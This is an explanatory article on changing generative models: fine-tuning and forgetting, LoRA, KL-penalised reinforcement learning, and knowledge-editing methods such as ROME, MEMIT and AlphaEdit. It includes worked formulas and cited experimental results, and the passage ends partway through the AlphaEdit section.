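# Changing what generative models know and do: fine-tuning, editing, steering and counterfactual generation

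## What can be changed in a generative model, and what would make a change predictable?

A generative model is a computer program that has learned from a large collection of examples to produce new ones of the same kind, such as text or images. Training one from scratch is expensive, so developers who want different behaviour usually change the model they already have. They may want to correct an outdated fact, remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, or give the model a friendlier tone. Researchers sometimes insert a falsehood to see what follows from it. Any of these changes can fail to have the intended effect or can have unintended ones, so it matters how much of this a developer can predict.

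### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program then samples one token, meaning it draws one at random according to those probabilities. It adds that token to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the text is complete.

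Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation inside one as a long series of additions. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions. For example, at the end of "The Louvre is in the city of", it can fetch what the model has computed at "Louvre". Each layer also has a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Researchers often compare this block to a lookup table in which certain patterns in the vector cause the block to add certain others. The running sum at each position is called the residual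 stream. In Gaperon, the model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, the residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide and passes through 32 layers.

A generative model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and they stay fixed while it runs. Its activations, which include the residual stream, are the numbers it computes for a particular input, so they change with each new text.

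After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual stream into one score for each token in the vocabulary. This score is the token's logit. A function named softmax then converts logits into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(logit of i) / sum of exp(logit of j) over all tokens j

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit of "Paris" is 3 higher than that of "Rome", the model gives "Paris" about 20 times the probability of "Rome", since exp(3) is about 20. Adding 3 to the logit of "Rome" would make the two equally likely.

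A developer could predict some changes exactly because the arithmetic of this last step is simple. Leaving aside a rescaling step, each logit is a sum of contributions from all the blocks, so a developer can calculate how much a vector added at the top of the stack will shift the logits. A change lower down is harder to predict because every later layer takes the altered stream as input, and the layers' outputs do not change in proportion to their inputs. The sampling loop then compounds the effect, because one different token changes the context for every token after it.

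### How an image generator differs

Most image generators are diffusion models, which are networks trained to reverse a process that gradually corrupts real data into noise (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025, *The Principles of Diffusion Models*). To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, forming the coarse structure before the fine detail.

The generator in the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) has three parts. A language model encodes the user's prompt, a transformer removes noise from a compressed version of the image, and a decoder expands the result into pixels. Many recent systems use flow matching, in which the network learns the direction of travel along a straight line between noise and the clean image. A developer can then estimate the finished image at any intermediate step by subtracting the predicted noise, as *On Color Alignment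 in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026) explains, whereas a language model offers no such preview of how its text will end. However, *Emu3.5* (2025) describes a model that produces pictures the way a language model produces text, by next-token prediction.

### Three places to act

The input is the easiest thing to change. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make models accept false claims. For one of their methods, they had a language model write 20 system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's text), each as convincing as possible, and kept the most effective one. Qwen-Image-2.0 has a separate module that rewrites short user requests into detailed ones before the generator receives them. Neither approach changes the model's weights, so the effect lasts only while the prompt is in use.

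A developer can also change the weights, either by fine-tuning (further training on new data) or by computing an edit directly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant into three types: imitation of good answers to instructions, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model then uses the new weights for every input, including inputs unrelated to the developer's purpose.

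The third place is the activations. In activation steering, the developer adds a chosen vector to the residual stream while the model runs, and can strengthen, weaken or remove it. Similarly, a developer can add a guidance term to an image generator's output at each denoising step.

Changing the prompt or the weights also changes the activations, because both affect the output only through what the model computes. Changes to prompts, weights and activations differ in how long they last and how many inputs they affect. The Qwen-Image-2.0 developers choose a remedy by diagnosing each failure. They improve the prompt rewriting if the model has the ability but misinterpreted the request, add training data if it lacks knowledge, and adjust the rewards if they attribute the failure to too little reinforcement learning.

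### What "knowledge" and "belief" mean here

People who work on these methods often say that a model knows or believes something. These words can describe a pattern of behaviour without implying that the model has an inner life. We can test for such a belief by checking whether attributing it to the model lets us predict what the model will do next.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this directly. They gave models 500 cases in each of three domains, for instance whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, and asked about each case in 16 ways, some calling for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They used some of the answers to infer one number per case, the model's supposed degree of belief, and then used that number to predict the other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly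 in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. "Belief" is therefore a useful shorthand for strong models, at least on yes-or-no questions like these, but a doubtful one for weak models.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a change of context easily alters what a model appears to believe, and that models readily take a description of a situation as a cue to play a role. A single correct answer is therefore poor evidence that a belief has changed. Slocum and colleagues test for what they call belief depth by checking whether a model uses an implanted claim in related tasks, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally as it represents true statements.

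### Three measures of a change

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, used an editing method called MEMIT to try to make GPT2-XL, a small, old language model, place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris.

Research on such edits has settled on three measures, which *MetaKE* (2026) calls the standard triad. Efficacy is the share of edits for which the model now gives the new answer to the original question. Generalization is the same share for rewordings of the question. Specificity is the share of unrelated questions on which the model's top answer is the same as before. Many researchers add the consequences of the new fact to the second measure or score them separately. For the Louvre the tests might look like this:

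| Measure | Example prompt | Answer that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | The Louvre is in the city of | Rome |
| Generalization to rewordings | To visit the Louvre, book a flight to | Rome |
| Generalization to consequences | The country where the Louvre stands is | Italy |
| Specificity | The Eiffel Tower is in the city of | Paris |

Ravfogel and colleagues took 75 sentences in which the original model had placed the Louvre in Paris, and worked out what the edited model would have written with the same random draws. The museum was in Rome in 54.6% of the results and still in Paris in the rest. They also replayed 500 continuations of unrelated Wikipedia openings, which a perfect edit would have left unchanged. The new texts differed from the originals by an edit distance of 10 to 15%, which is roughly the share of the text one would have to alter to turn one version into the other.

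Some of the changes are hard to classify. In one original sentence, a Bernard le Gendre founded the Louvre in Paris in 1308; in the replay, the founder was Pope Hadrian and the year was 1108. The papal founder could be a side effect or a sensible consequence of putting the museum in Rome, and the edit doesn't determine which. Slocum and colleagues meet the same difficulty with a false law of gravity, which might or might not change the length of the year, so they first write a detailed description of the world in which the law is true. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) instead scores separate classes of consequence, including logical implications, two-step inferences and other names for the same subject. Both approaches require someone to decide what ought to change before a score can be interpreted.

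The test conditions matter as much. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that editing methods that scored about 96% on the usual tests succeeded only 38.5% of the time in ordinary question answering. Much of the gap came from teacher forcing, in which the tester feeds the model the correct answer token by token and scores each next-token prediction, so an early mistake doesn't affect later predictions. The usual tests also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer, which hid any nonsense that followed.

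Specificity is the least trustworthy of the three. Testers often compare the edited model's answers with reference answers from a dataset, without checking the model's answers before the edit. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, checked 2,000 such questions from a popular dataset on an unedited Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. Only about 33% of the reference answers matched the model's own. In Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, an unedited model scored only 38.2% on specificity with teacher forcing, even though nothing in it had changed, and one editing method raised the score to 49.2%. Liu and colleagues propose comparing the model's next-token probabilities before and after the edit, so that an unchanged model shows zero difference. *SUIT* (2025) similarly uses the model's own pre-edit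 response as the reference on the dataset that Liu and colleagues checked.

### Judges and probes

Exact matching fails when a correct answer can take many forms ("MIT" for "Massachusetts Institute of Technology"), and people cannot read thousands of long answers. Researchers therefore often use an LLM judge, a second language model that scores the outputs against written instructions. Yang and colleagues found that their judge agreed with human readers better than exact matching did.

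Using an LLM as a judge also causes problems. Gu and colleagues note that the scores depend heavily on how the tester words the instructions, and that a judge may have to assess hundreds of tokens of output when the expected answer has fewer than five. In their own comparison of editing methods, AlphaEdit scored 78.0% on efficacy and RLEdit 72.5% under exact matching, a gap of 5.5 percentage points. With an LLM judge, AlphaEdit scored 84.4% and RLEdit 58.9%, a gap of 25.5 points. A judge also scores only the answers it receives. Slocum and colleagues discard ambiguous answers, and on questions about events after the model's training data ended, the original model declined to answer about half the time and the fine-tuned model a fifth of the time, so the two percentages they report there are based on different shares of the questions.

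A judge reads only text. Gu and colleagues describe an edited model that gave the new answer, "DC Universe", when asked directly, but chose its old answer, "New Gods", when a multiple-choice question offered both. To examine a model's activations, researchers use probes, which are simple classifiers that estimate some property from the activations, such as whether the statement in the input is true. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned number and adds up the results. Slocum and colleagues found that well-prompted models used a false claim in ordinary tasks but represented it differently from genuine knowledge, a difference their answers would not have revealed.

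A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. If the true statements in the probe's training set are also the more familiar ones, the probe may have learned to detect familiarity rather than truth. Changing the model's weights can also shift the activations enough to make a probe fitted to the old model inaccurate on the new one.

### Four grades of predictability

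Everything so far is measurement, in which someone makes the change and then examines the result. A forecast can use only what is available before the change, such as the original model, the training data or vector, the method, and the record of earlier changes. This difference matters in practice because a measurement comes after the developer has done the work of making the change, and it covers only what the testers thought to test.

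Forecasts also differ in how much they predict. The simplest gives only the direction of the intended effect, for example that "Rome" will be more likely after the edit than before. This is usually safe, because the editing method searches for weights that produce that effect. Predicting the size of the effect is harder. Under the usual tests, Yang and colleagues measured a 99.7% success rate for MEMIT on Llama 2, a different model from GPT2-XL, and anyone who relied on a figure like that would have been badly wrong about the 54.6% for the Louvre.

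A more ambitious forecast lists the side effects. For the Louvre edit, it might name the museum's founder, the other museums of Paris, and French museums in general. The list can be wrong because it omits things that change or includes things that don't. Both errors have to count, because otherwise a forecaster could succeed by listing everything. The most demanding forecast also gives the direction of each side effect. For example, it says whether the edit will make the model more likely to place the Musée d'Orsay in Rome too, or more likely to place it in Paris.

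The regularity that Smolin and Wilder found is somewhat encouraging, because a model whose many answers follow from one number should be easier to predict than one whose answers are unrelated. But they infer that number from answers the model has already given, so applying their method to an edited model would require making the edit first and then questioning the model.

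## How does fine-tuning change a model, and what does the model lose?

In supervised fine-tuning, each training example pairs a prompt with an answer for the model to imitate. A hospital might use a few thousand patient questions with replies from its doctors. The developer wants to improve the model's answers to such questions without changing anything else, but training often damages other abilities. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting when the loss is drastic.

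### One training step

The training program gives the model the prompt and the correct answer together. It reads off the probability that the model assigns to each token of the answer, given everything before that token. The loss adds up the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

loss = −[log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + ...]

A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The program then computes the gradient, which lists how quickly the loss would grow if each weight increased slightly, and moves every weight a little in the opposite direction:

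new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The number η is the learning rate. In practice, the program averages the gradient over a batch of examples before each step, and it may make several full passes through the dataset, called epochs.

If the program could adjust the logits directly, the effect would be easy to contain. It would raise the correct token's logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is that token's current probability, and lower the others. But it can only adjust the weights, which all other inputs share. For some unrelated text, one small step changes the loss by approximately

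−η × (gradient for the unrelated text · gradient for the training example)

where the dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the products. If both texts call for similar changes to the weights, the sum is positive and the model improves on both. If they call for opposite changes, learning the first makes the model worse at the second. The formula holds for one small step. A full run takes hundreds or thousands, and the gradients change along the way, so a calculation at the start is only a rough guide to the end.

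### Style changes quickly and facts slowly

A model trained on medical abstracts learns their topic and style much faster than their facts. Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, trained three older models on up to a million abstracts from the biomedical database PubMed. They had ChatGPT rewrite test documents to change only the topic, the style or the truth of the facts. Topic and style accounted for most of the improvement on PubMed and most of the deterioration on ordinary web text. As expected, rap lyrics lost more probability than casual prose, since they are less like an abstract.

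Some apparent forgetting may therefore be a change in how the model writes rather than a loss of knowledge. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, found signs of this when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, and tested nine of its earlier abilities. Most of the damage was in tasks where the model had to write something, such as code, mathematical solutions or refusals of harmful requests, while scores on multiple-choice tests stayed comparatively stable. This evidence is only suggestive because the two groups of tests also cover different abilities. Joshi and colleagues propose testing the same ability in both formats.

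Changes in opinion are harder to predict. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a study from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, trained models on liberal or conservative conversations. The effect of this training weakened as the test questions moved further in meaning from the training data, but it still changed the models' behaviour on a practical task that tests for gender bias. A developer who saw the effect weaken might have wrongly expected that task to be unaffected. Training on synthetic documents about subjects such as factory farming changed the sentiment of direct answers but not behaviour on practical tasks.

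In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one model to prefer coastal American sports teams and another to prefer Southern ones, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both models' political answers differed greatly from the original model's, but they usually resembled each other and had no clear liberal or conservative lean. Shared internal components may partly explain why fine-tuning on one topic changes answers on another. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues identify neurons that govern a model's stance on several political topics.

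### LoRA: training a small added matrix

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and learns an addition to each chosen weight matrix W:

new matrix = W + BA

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096, so together they contain 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. The product BA has the same dimensions as W, but it can alter the layer's output in only 16 independent directions. Developers usually multiply BA by a scaling constant. They also usually start B at zero, so that the model is unchanged when training begins.

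In *LoRA Without Regret*, the AI company Thinking Machines compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, using ranks from 1 to 512 and tuning the learning rate for each. LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets when it was applied to the feed-forward blocks as well as attention and used a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning. On larger datasets, low-rank versions fell behind after a number of steps that depended on the rank. In reinforcement learning, even rank 1 was enough. Thinking Machines attributes this to how little information reinforcement learning supplies. Marking 32 attempts at each of 10,000 mathematics problems right or wrong gives at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 addition to an 8-billion-weight Llama model has about 3 million adjustable numbers.

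*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structures, even when they learn equally well. Evidence on forgetting is mixed. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested BERT, an older model that classifies text, by training it on several tasks in sequence. Average forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA, but LoRA's final average accuracy was lower, at 59.5% against 64.5%.

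Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a small language model on mathematical text and found instead that LoRA learned less and forgot more. But they used the same low learning rate for every method, and the Thinking Machines result suggests that this put LoRA at a disadvantage.

A lower rank therefore does not reliably protect a model's old abilities. Zhang and Wu found that adjusting 0.02% of a model's weights shifted its topic and style about as far as full fine-tuning did, although low rank did hinder the learning of facts. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) reports that LoRA typically uses far fewer directions than its rank allows. Adding a penalty that spread the change over more directions improved predictions of Wikipedia text at every tested rank of 16 or more. If confining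 the change to fewer directions protected old abilities, the penalty should have made these predictions worse.

### Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and a checker or a second model scores them. GRPO, a common algorithm, has the model answer each prompt several times. It raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of those below. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

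objective = average reward − β × KL

KL = average of [log p_new(y) − log p_start(y)] over answers y from the new model

This quantity, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities. It grows when the new model favours answers that the starting model considered unlikely. As Lambert shows, the model that maximises the objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

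p_start(y) × exp(reward of y / β)

Two answers with the same reward therefore keep their original odds relative to each other. Suppose the starting model writes "four" 60% of the time, "4" 30% of the time and a wrong answer 10% of the time. If both correct forms earn the same reward, reinforcement learning can remove the errors and keep the two-to-one ratio of "four" to "4". Supervised training on examples that always have "4" would push the probability of "four" towards zero, even though both forms are correct.

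The penalty does little to keep training from making wrong answers less likely. At β = 0.05, a typical small value, the odds of an answer with reward 1 over an answer with reward 0 rise by a factor of exp(20), or nearly 500 million. Developers can also mix ordinary pretraining text into the objective. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, an early assistant model, to reverse drops in its scores on public language tests.

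### How much each method forgets

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen models on one task at a time and tested them on the other tasks, competition mathematics, and two sets of safety questions. Supervised fine-tuning used correct answers from a larger Llama model, and reinforcement learning used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The table gives the change in percentage points. A negative loss means the other abilities improved slightly.

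| Model and training task | Supervised: gain on task | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain on task | Reinforcement: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
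| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the reduced forgetting to on-policy data, meaning text that the model itself generates as training proceeds, rather than to the drift penalty. Removing the penalty made little difference except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions. Supervised training on answers collected once from the starting model still caused severe forgetting, but when they collected fresh answers at the start of each epoch, the model forgot little or nothing and learned the task just as well.

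In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a quantity that would predict how much a model forgets, regardless of the fine-tuning method. They first trained a tiny network to recognise digits and items of clothing. Then they trained it further to tell odd digits from even ones. They accepted any even digit as a correct label for an even image, so the task had many equally good solutions, as most language tasks do.

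Shenfeld and colleagues plotted how much the tiny network forgot about the clothing against its KL divergence from the original network, measured only on the digits. The results followed a single curve, which accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. In language models, a similar curve accounted for 71%. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34 to 58% in the tiny network. They also worked out the labels that would solve the digit task with the least divergence. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, which is good evidence that forgetting depends more on the model that training produces than on the training algorithm.

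A developer can measure this divergence without any data from old tasks, but only once training is under way. It indicates how much the model will forget, but not which abilities will suffer. The relationship between divergence and forgetting also didn't always hold in Chen and colleagues' experiments. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), which compares the methods on a 3-billion-weight Qwen model, likewise finds that divergence doesn't fully predict forgetting. In that comparison, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's internal circuits (groups of components that together carry out a task), but the model learned the new task more slowly.

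How much a model forgets also depends on the source of the supervised answers. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training on answers from a large Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model, whose own outputs were presumably closer to those answers. The fine-tuned Qwen model even beat the reinforcement-trained models on one test of difficult science questions.

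### How much of the gap comes from the settings

Joshi and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons exaggerated the forgetting from supervised fine-tuning because they chose training settings only by performance on the new task. They repeated one of Chen and colleagues' worst cases, Llama trained on general knowledge, with different settings, and the model matched GRPO's gain with essentially no loss elsewhere. On a task of choosing software tools, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered Qwen's score on the task by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points on its earlier abilities.

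Tuning the settings helped more in some cases than in others. On US bar exam questions, ordinary supervised training with the best balance of gains and losses gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 on other tasks. An on-policy variant, in which the model learns from its own answers with a correct example as a guide, gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. Shenfeld and colleagues had also tried dozens of settings for each method, and their best supervised runs still caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning. Poor settings probably explain much of the gap in the table, but on-policy training still seems the more forgiving choice.

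During reinforcement learning, a model can also lose abilities it has just learned. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) saved the successful answers from reinforcement learning runs, then trained fresh copies of the starting model on them by supervised learning, either in the original order or shuffled. On coding problems with a 3-billion-weight Llama model, final success rates averaged 12.4 points below the best level reached on each problem when the answers were in their original order, and 4.3 points below when they were shuffled.

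The original order is harmful partly because GRPO learns by comparing a model's attempts at the same problem, so it learns nothing when they all succeed or all fail. Once the model has mastered a problem, that problem stops contributing to training, and later updates can undo what the model learned from it. Mixing old successes back into actual reinforcement learning reduced this forgetting. These results concern the kind of problems being trained, so they are compatible with the small losses on other tasks that Chen and colleagues report.

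### What a developer can adjust

A lower learning rate usually reduces forgetting but makes training longer. Marek and colleagues found that, below a certain point, halving the rate doubled the number of steps needed, with no further benefit. When Chen and colleagues tried a rate ten times lower, the model failed to reach the same performance even with more epochs. Joshi and colleagues did better, possibly because they also used smaller batches, which give more steps per epoch.

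Training for more epochs can increase both learning and forgetting. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), a LoRA-trained model reached its best mathematics score around epoch 12, but by then it had lost about 5.5 points on earlier abilities. A short run isn't necessarily safe either, since Joshi and colleagues saw catastrophic forgetting begin early in training. They couldn't detect it from the training loss or from how far the weights had moved, so they had to test old abilities directly. Three well-chosen tests led them to the same settings as all nine.

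Developers can protect old abilities more directly with replay, which includes some earlier training data, or text like it, in the new training. *Forget About It* (2025) tests this on a model that learned mathematics and then law. When mathematics made up 1% of the input, the model scored 2.25 points higher in mathematics and 0.69 points lower in law than it did with one setting of a method that uses no old data. At 10%, the differences were 3.51 and 1.67 points. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026), however, replay alone had little effect on models with a billion weights.

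Developers often lack a model's original training data, but the model can generate a substitute. Marek and colleagues had a small Llama assistant write text, prompted only with the marker that opens a document. They then trained it to write code in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, while penalising any change in its predictions on that text. This almost eliminated forgetting on general-knowledge tests. Adding ordinary next-token training on another model's pretraining data caused more forgetting than training on Verilog alone, possibly because the model had to learn that unfamiliar text too.

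Replay needs spare capacity in the model. Marek and colleagues trained tiny models on English and then on Spanish. A model trained on 20 tokens of text per weight could learn Spanish without getting worse at English, but one trained on 17,000 could not, even with the penalty. Some small commercial models have been trained on up to 60,000 tokens per weight, so this limit may matter in practice.

*Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) comes closest to predicting forgetting from the training settings alone. It fits a formula that uses the model's size, the amount of fine-tuning data and the share of pretraining data in the mix to estimate how much worse the model will become at predicting its original training text. That share barely affected how well the model learned the new material. The formula needs separate coefficients for each subject area,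 so a developer has to do some fine-tuning runs in an area before predicting the results of later ones there.

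## Can a single fact be rewritten directly in the weights?

Knowledge editing changes a fact without the training run that fine-tuning requires. An editing program takes a prompt, such as "The Louvre is in the city of", and a new answer, "Rome", and computes a change to one or a few weight matrices that should replace this fact and leave everything else unchanged. The best-known methods, ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, grew out of a theory about where transformers store facts.

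### Feed-forward blocks as a store of keys and values

A feed-forward block has two weight matrices with a simple non-linear function σ between them. Leaving aside rescaling and constant terms, it turns an input x from the residual stream into an output in two steps:

k = σ(W_in x)

output = W k

According to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the vector k usually has four times as many entries as the residual stream. The comparison with a lookup table comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020). Each entry of k measures how well the input matches one pattern, and the block adds the corresponding column of W when the match is good.

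Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treated the whole vector k as the key and the whole output as the value. On this view, the key at the word "Louvre" identifies the museum, and multiplying that key by W retrieves the information the model has stored about the museum.

### Causal tracing

To find out which blocks retrieve a fact, Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, the model answered "Seattle", and they saved all its activations. In the second, they added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely. In the third, they added the same noise but restored one saved activation, at one token and one layer. If the probability of "Seattle" recovered, that activation carried information the model needed for the answer.

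Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at the last token of the subject, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring the outputs of feed-forward blocks at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers look up the subject's properties at its last token, and that attention later copies the relevant information to the end of the prompt.

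### The rank-one update

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) tests this theory by writing a new key and value into one block. To get the key k\*, it runs the model on short random texts that end with the subject and averages the keys at the subject's last token. To get the value v\*, it uses gradient descent to find an output vector that makes the model answer "Rome". A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "The Louvre is a" close to what they were, so that the model still describes the Louvre as a museum.

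The program then needs a change Δ to the matrix W such that (W + Δ)k\* = v\*. Many changes would do this, and ROME picks the one that least disturbs the keys already in use. Let those keys be the columns of a matrix K. If W already fits their values as well as possible in the least-squares sense, Δ adds a squared error of exactly ‖ΔK‖². The problem is therefore to minimise ‖ΔK‖² while requiring Δk\* = r, where r = v\* − Wk\* is the gap between the wanted output and the current one. Writing C = KKᵀ and solving with a Lagrange multiplier gives

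Δ = r (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀ C⁻¹ k\*)

This is one column times one row, so it has rank one, like the smallest possible LoRA. Nobody can list every key a model uses, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

The formula also gives the effect on any other key k:

Δk = r × (k\*ᵀ C⁻¹ k) / (k\*ᵀ C⁻¹ k\*)

The edit shifts the block's output for every key by a multiple of the same vector r, and the multiple depends on how much the key overlaps with the edited one. For example, suppose W and C are both the 2×2 identity matrix, so that each key initially returns itself, and the edit should make the key (1, 0) return (0, 1). Then r = (−1, 1), and the new matrix has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

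| Key | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1), no overlap | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8), partial overlap | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

The third key has moved by 0.6 times r, although the edit did not target it. If the key for the Musée d'Orsay overlaps with the key for the Louvre in this way, changing the Louvre's stored location to Rome will also shift the Musée d'Orsay's in the same direction.

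Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset they built of 21,919 false facts. To pass, an edit only has to make the new answer more probable than the old one. On GPT-2 XL, ROME passed essentially every test on the edited prompts and 96.4% on rewordings. For neighbouring subjects, whose answers should not change, the right answer was more probable than the false one in 75.4% of tests, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning a single layer scored 87.9% on rewordings but only 40.4% on neighbouring subjects.

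ROME's edits work in one direction only. Changing a model's answers about the Space Needle does not change its answer to a question about Seattle's iconic landmark, which needs a separate edit.

### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) argues that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit. For a given fact, the strength of the tracing effect at a layer barely predicts how well an edit there will work, and edits can succeed at layers where the effect is weak. This is possible because tracing finds activations that carry the old fact, while an edit only has to add something to the residual stream that outweighs it, which many layers can do.

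One reply is that tracing and editing results agree on average. When Meng and colleagues tried ROME at different tokens and layers, it worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers. Generalization peaked at layer 18, close to the tracing peak at layer 15. They also conjectured that any of the middle blocks could store any fact. If so, we shouldn't expect tracing one fact to identify a best layer for editing it.

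Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, made the same comparison on newer models. Tracing and editing again both pointed to the last token of the subject, but the best layers for editing only partly overlapped with those identified by tracing, so they chose layers by trying them. There is good evidence for editing at that token, but the layer is best chosen by testing edits directly.

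### From one edit to thousands

ROME handles one fact at a time, and on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, its performance started to fall at 32 successive edits. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, designed MEMIT to write thousands of facts together. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that the two methods have the same aims, but ROME requires the exact new value while MEMIT accepts a compromise between new values and old ones. If the columns of K₁ are the new keys and the columns of R are the corresponding gaps, MEMIT's change to a block is

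Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

In the two-dimensional example, this formula would move the output for (1, 0) only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5). In practice, the developer scales C to set how strongly the formula preserves the old associations.

MEMIT also spreads the edit over several blocks (in GPT-J, those in layers 3 to 8). It first finds the residual-stream vector at layer 8 that would produce the new answer. It then changes layer 3 to close a sixth of the gap between the current vector and that target, layer 4 to close a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 closes the rest. It recomputes the activations after each change because altering one layer changes the keys in the layers above.

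After 10,000 simultaneous edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9% on the edited prompts and 88.6% on rewordings. On neighbouring subjects it scored 73.7%, compared with 83.5% for the original model. ROME, applied 10,000 times in sequence, scored about 50% on all three, about the same as guessing between two answers.

### Protecting old knowledge by projection

Developers often need to make edits over months rather than all at once. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied ROME and MEMIT to GPT-J one fact at a time. Scores on neighbouring facts declined steadily, and the model also lost earlier edits, almost three times as many with ROME as with MEMIT.

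Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to rule out such damage by restricting the directions in which an edit can act. They collect keys for 100,000 Wikipedia facts in a matrix K₀ and look for directions that those keys do not use. A projection matrix P keeps only these directions, so that PK₀ = 0. Replacing Δ with ΔP then leaves every protected output unchanged:

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

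Within this restriction, AlphaEdit looks for the change that best fits the new facts, with penalties for large changes and for disturbing earlier edits.

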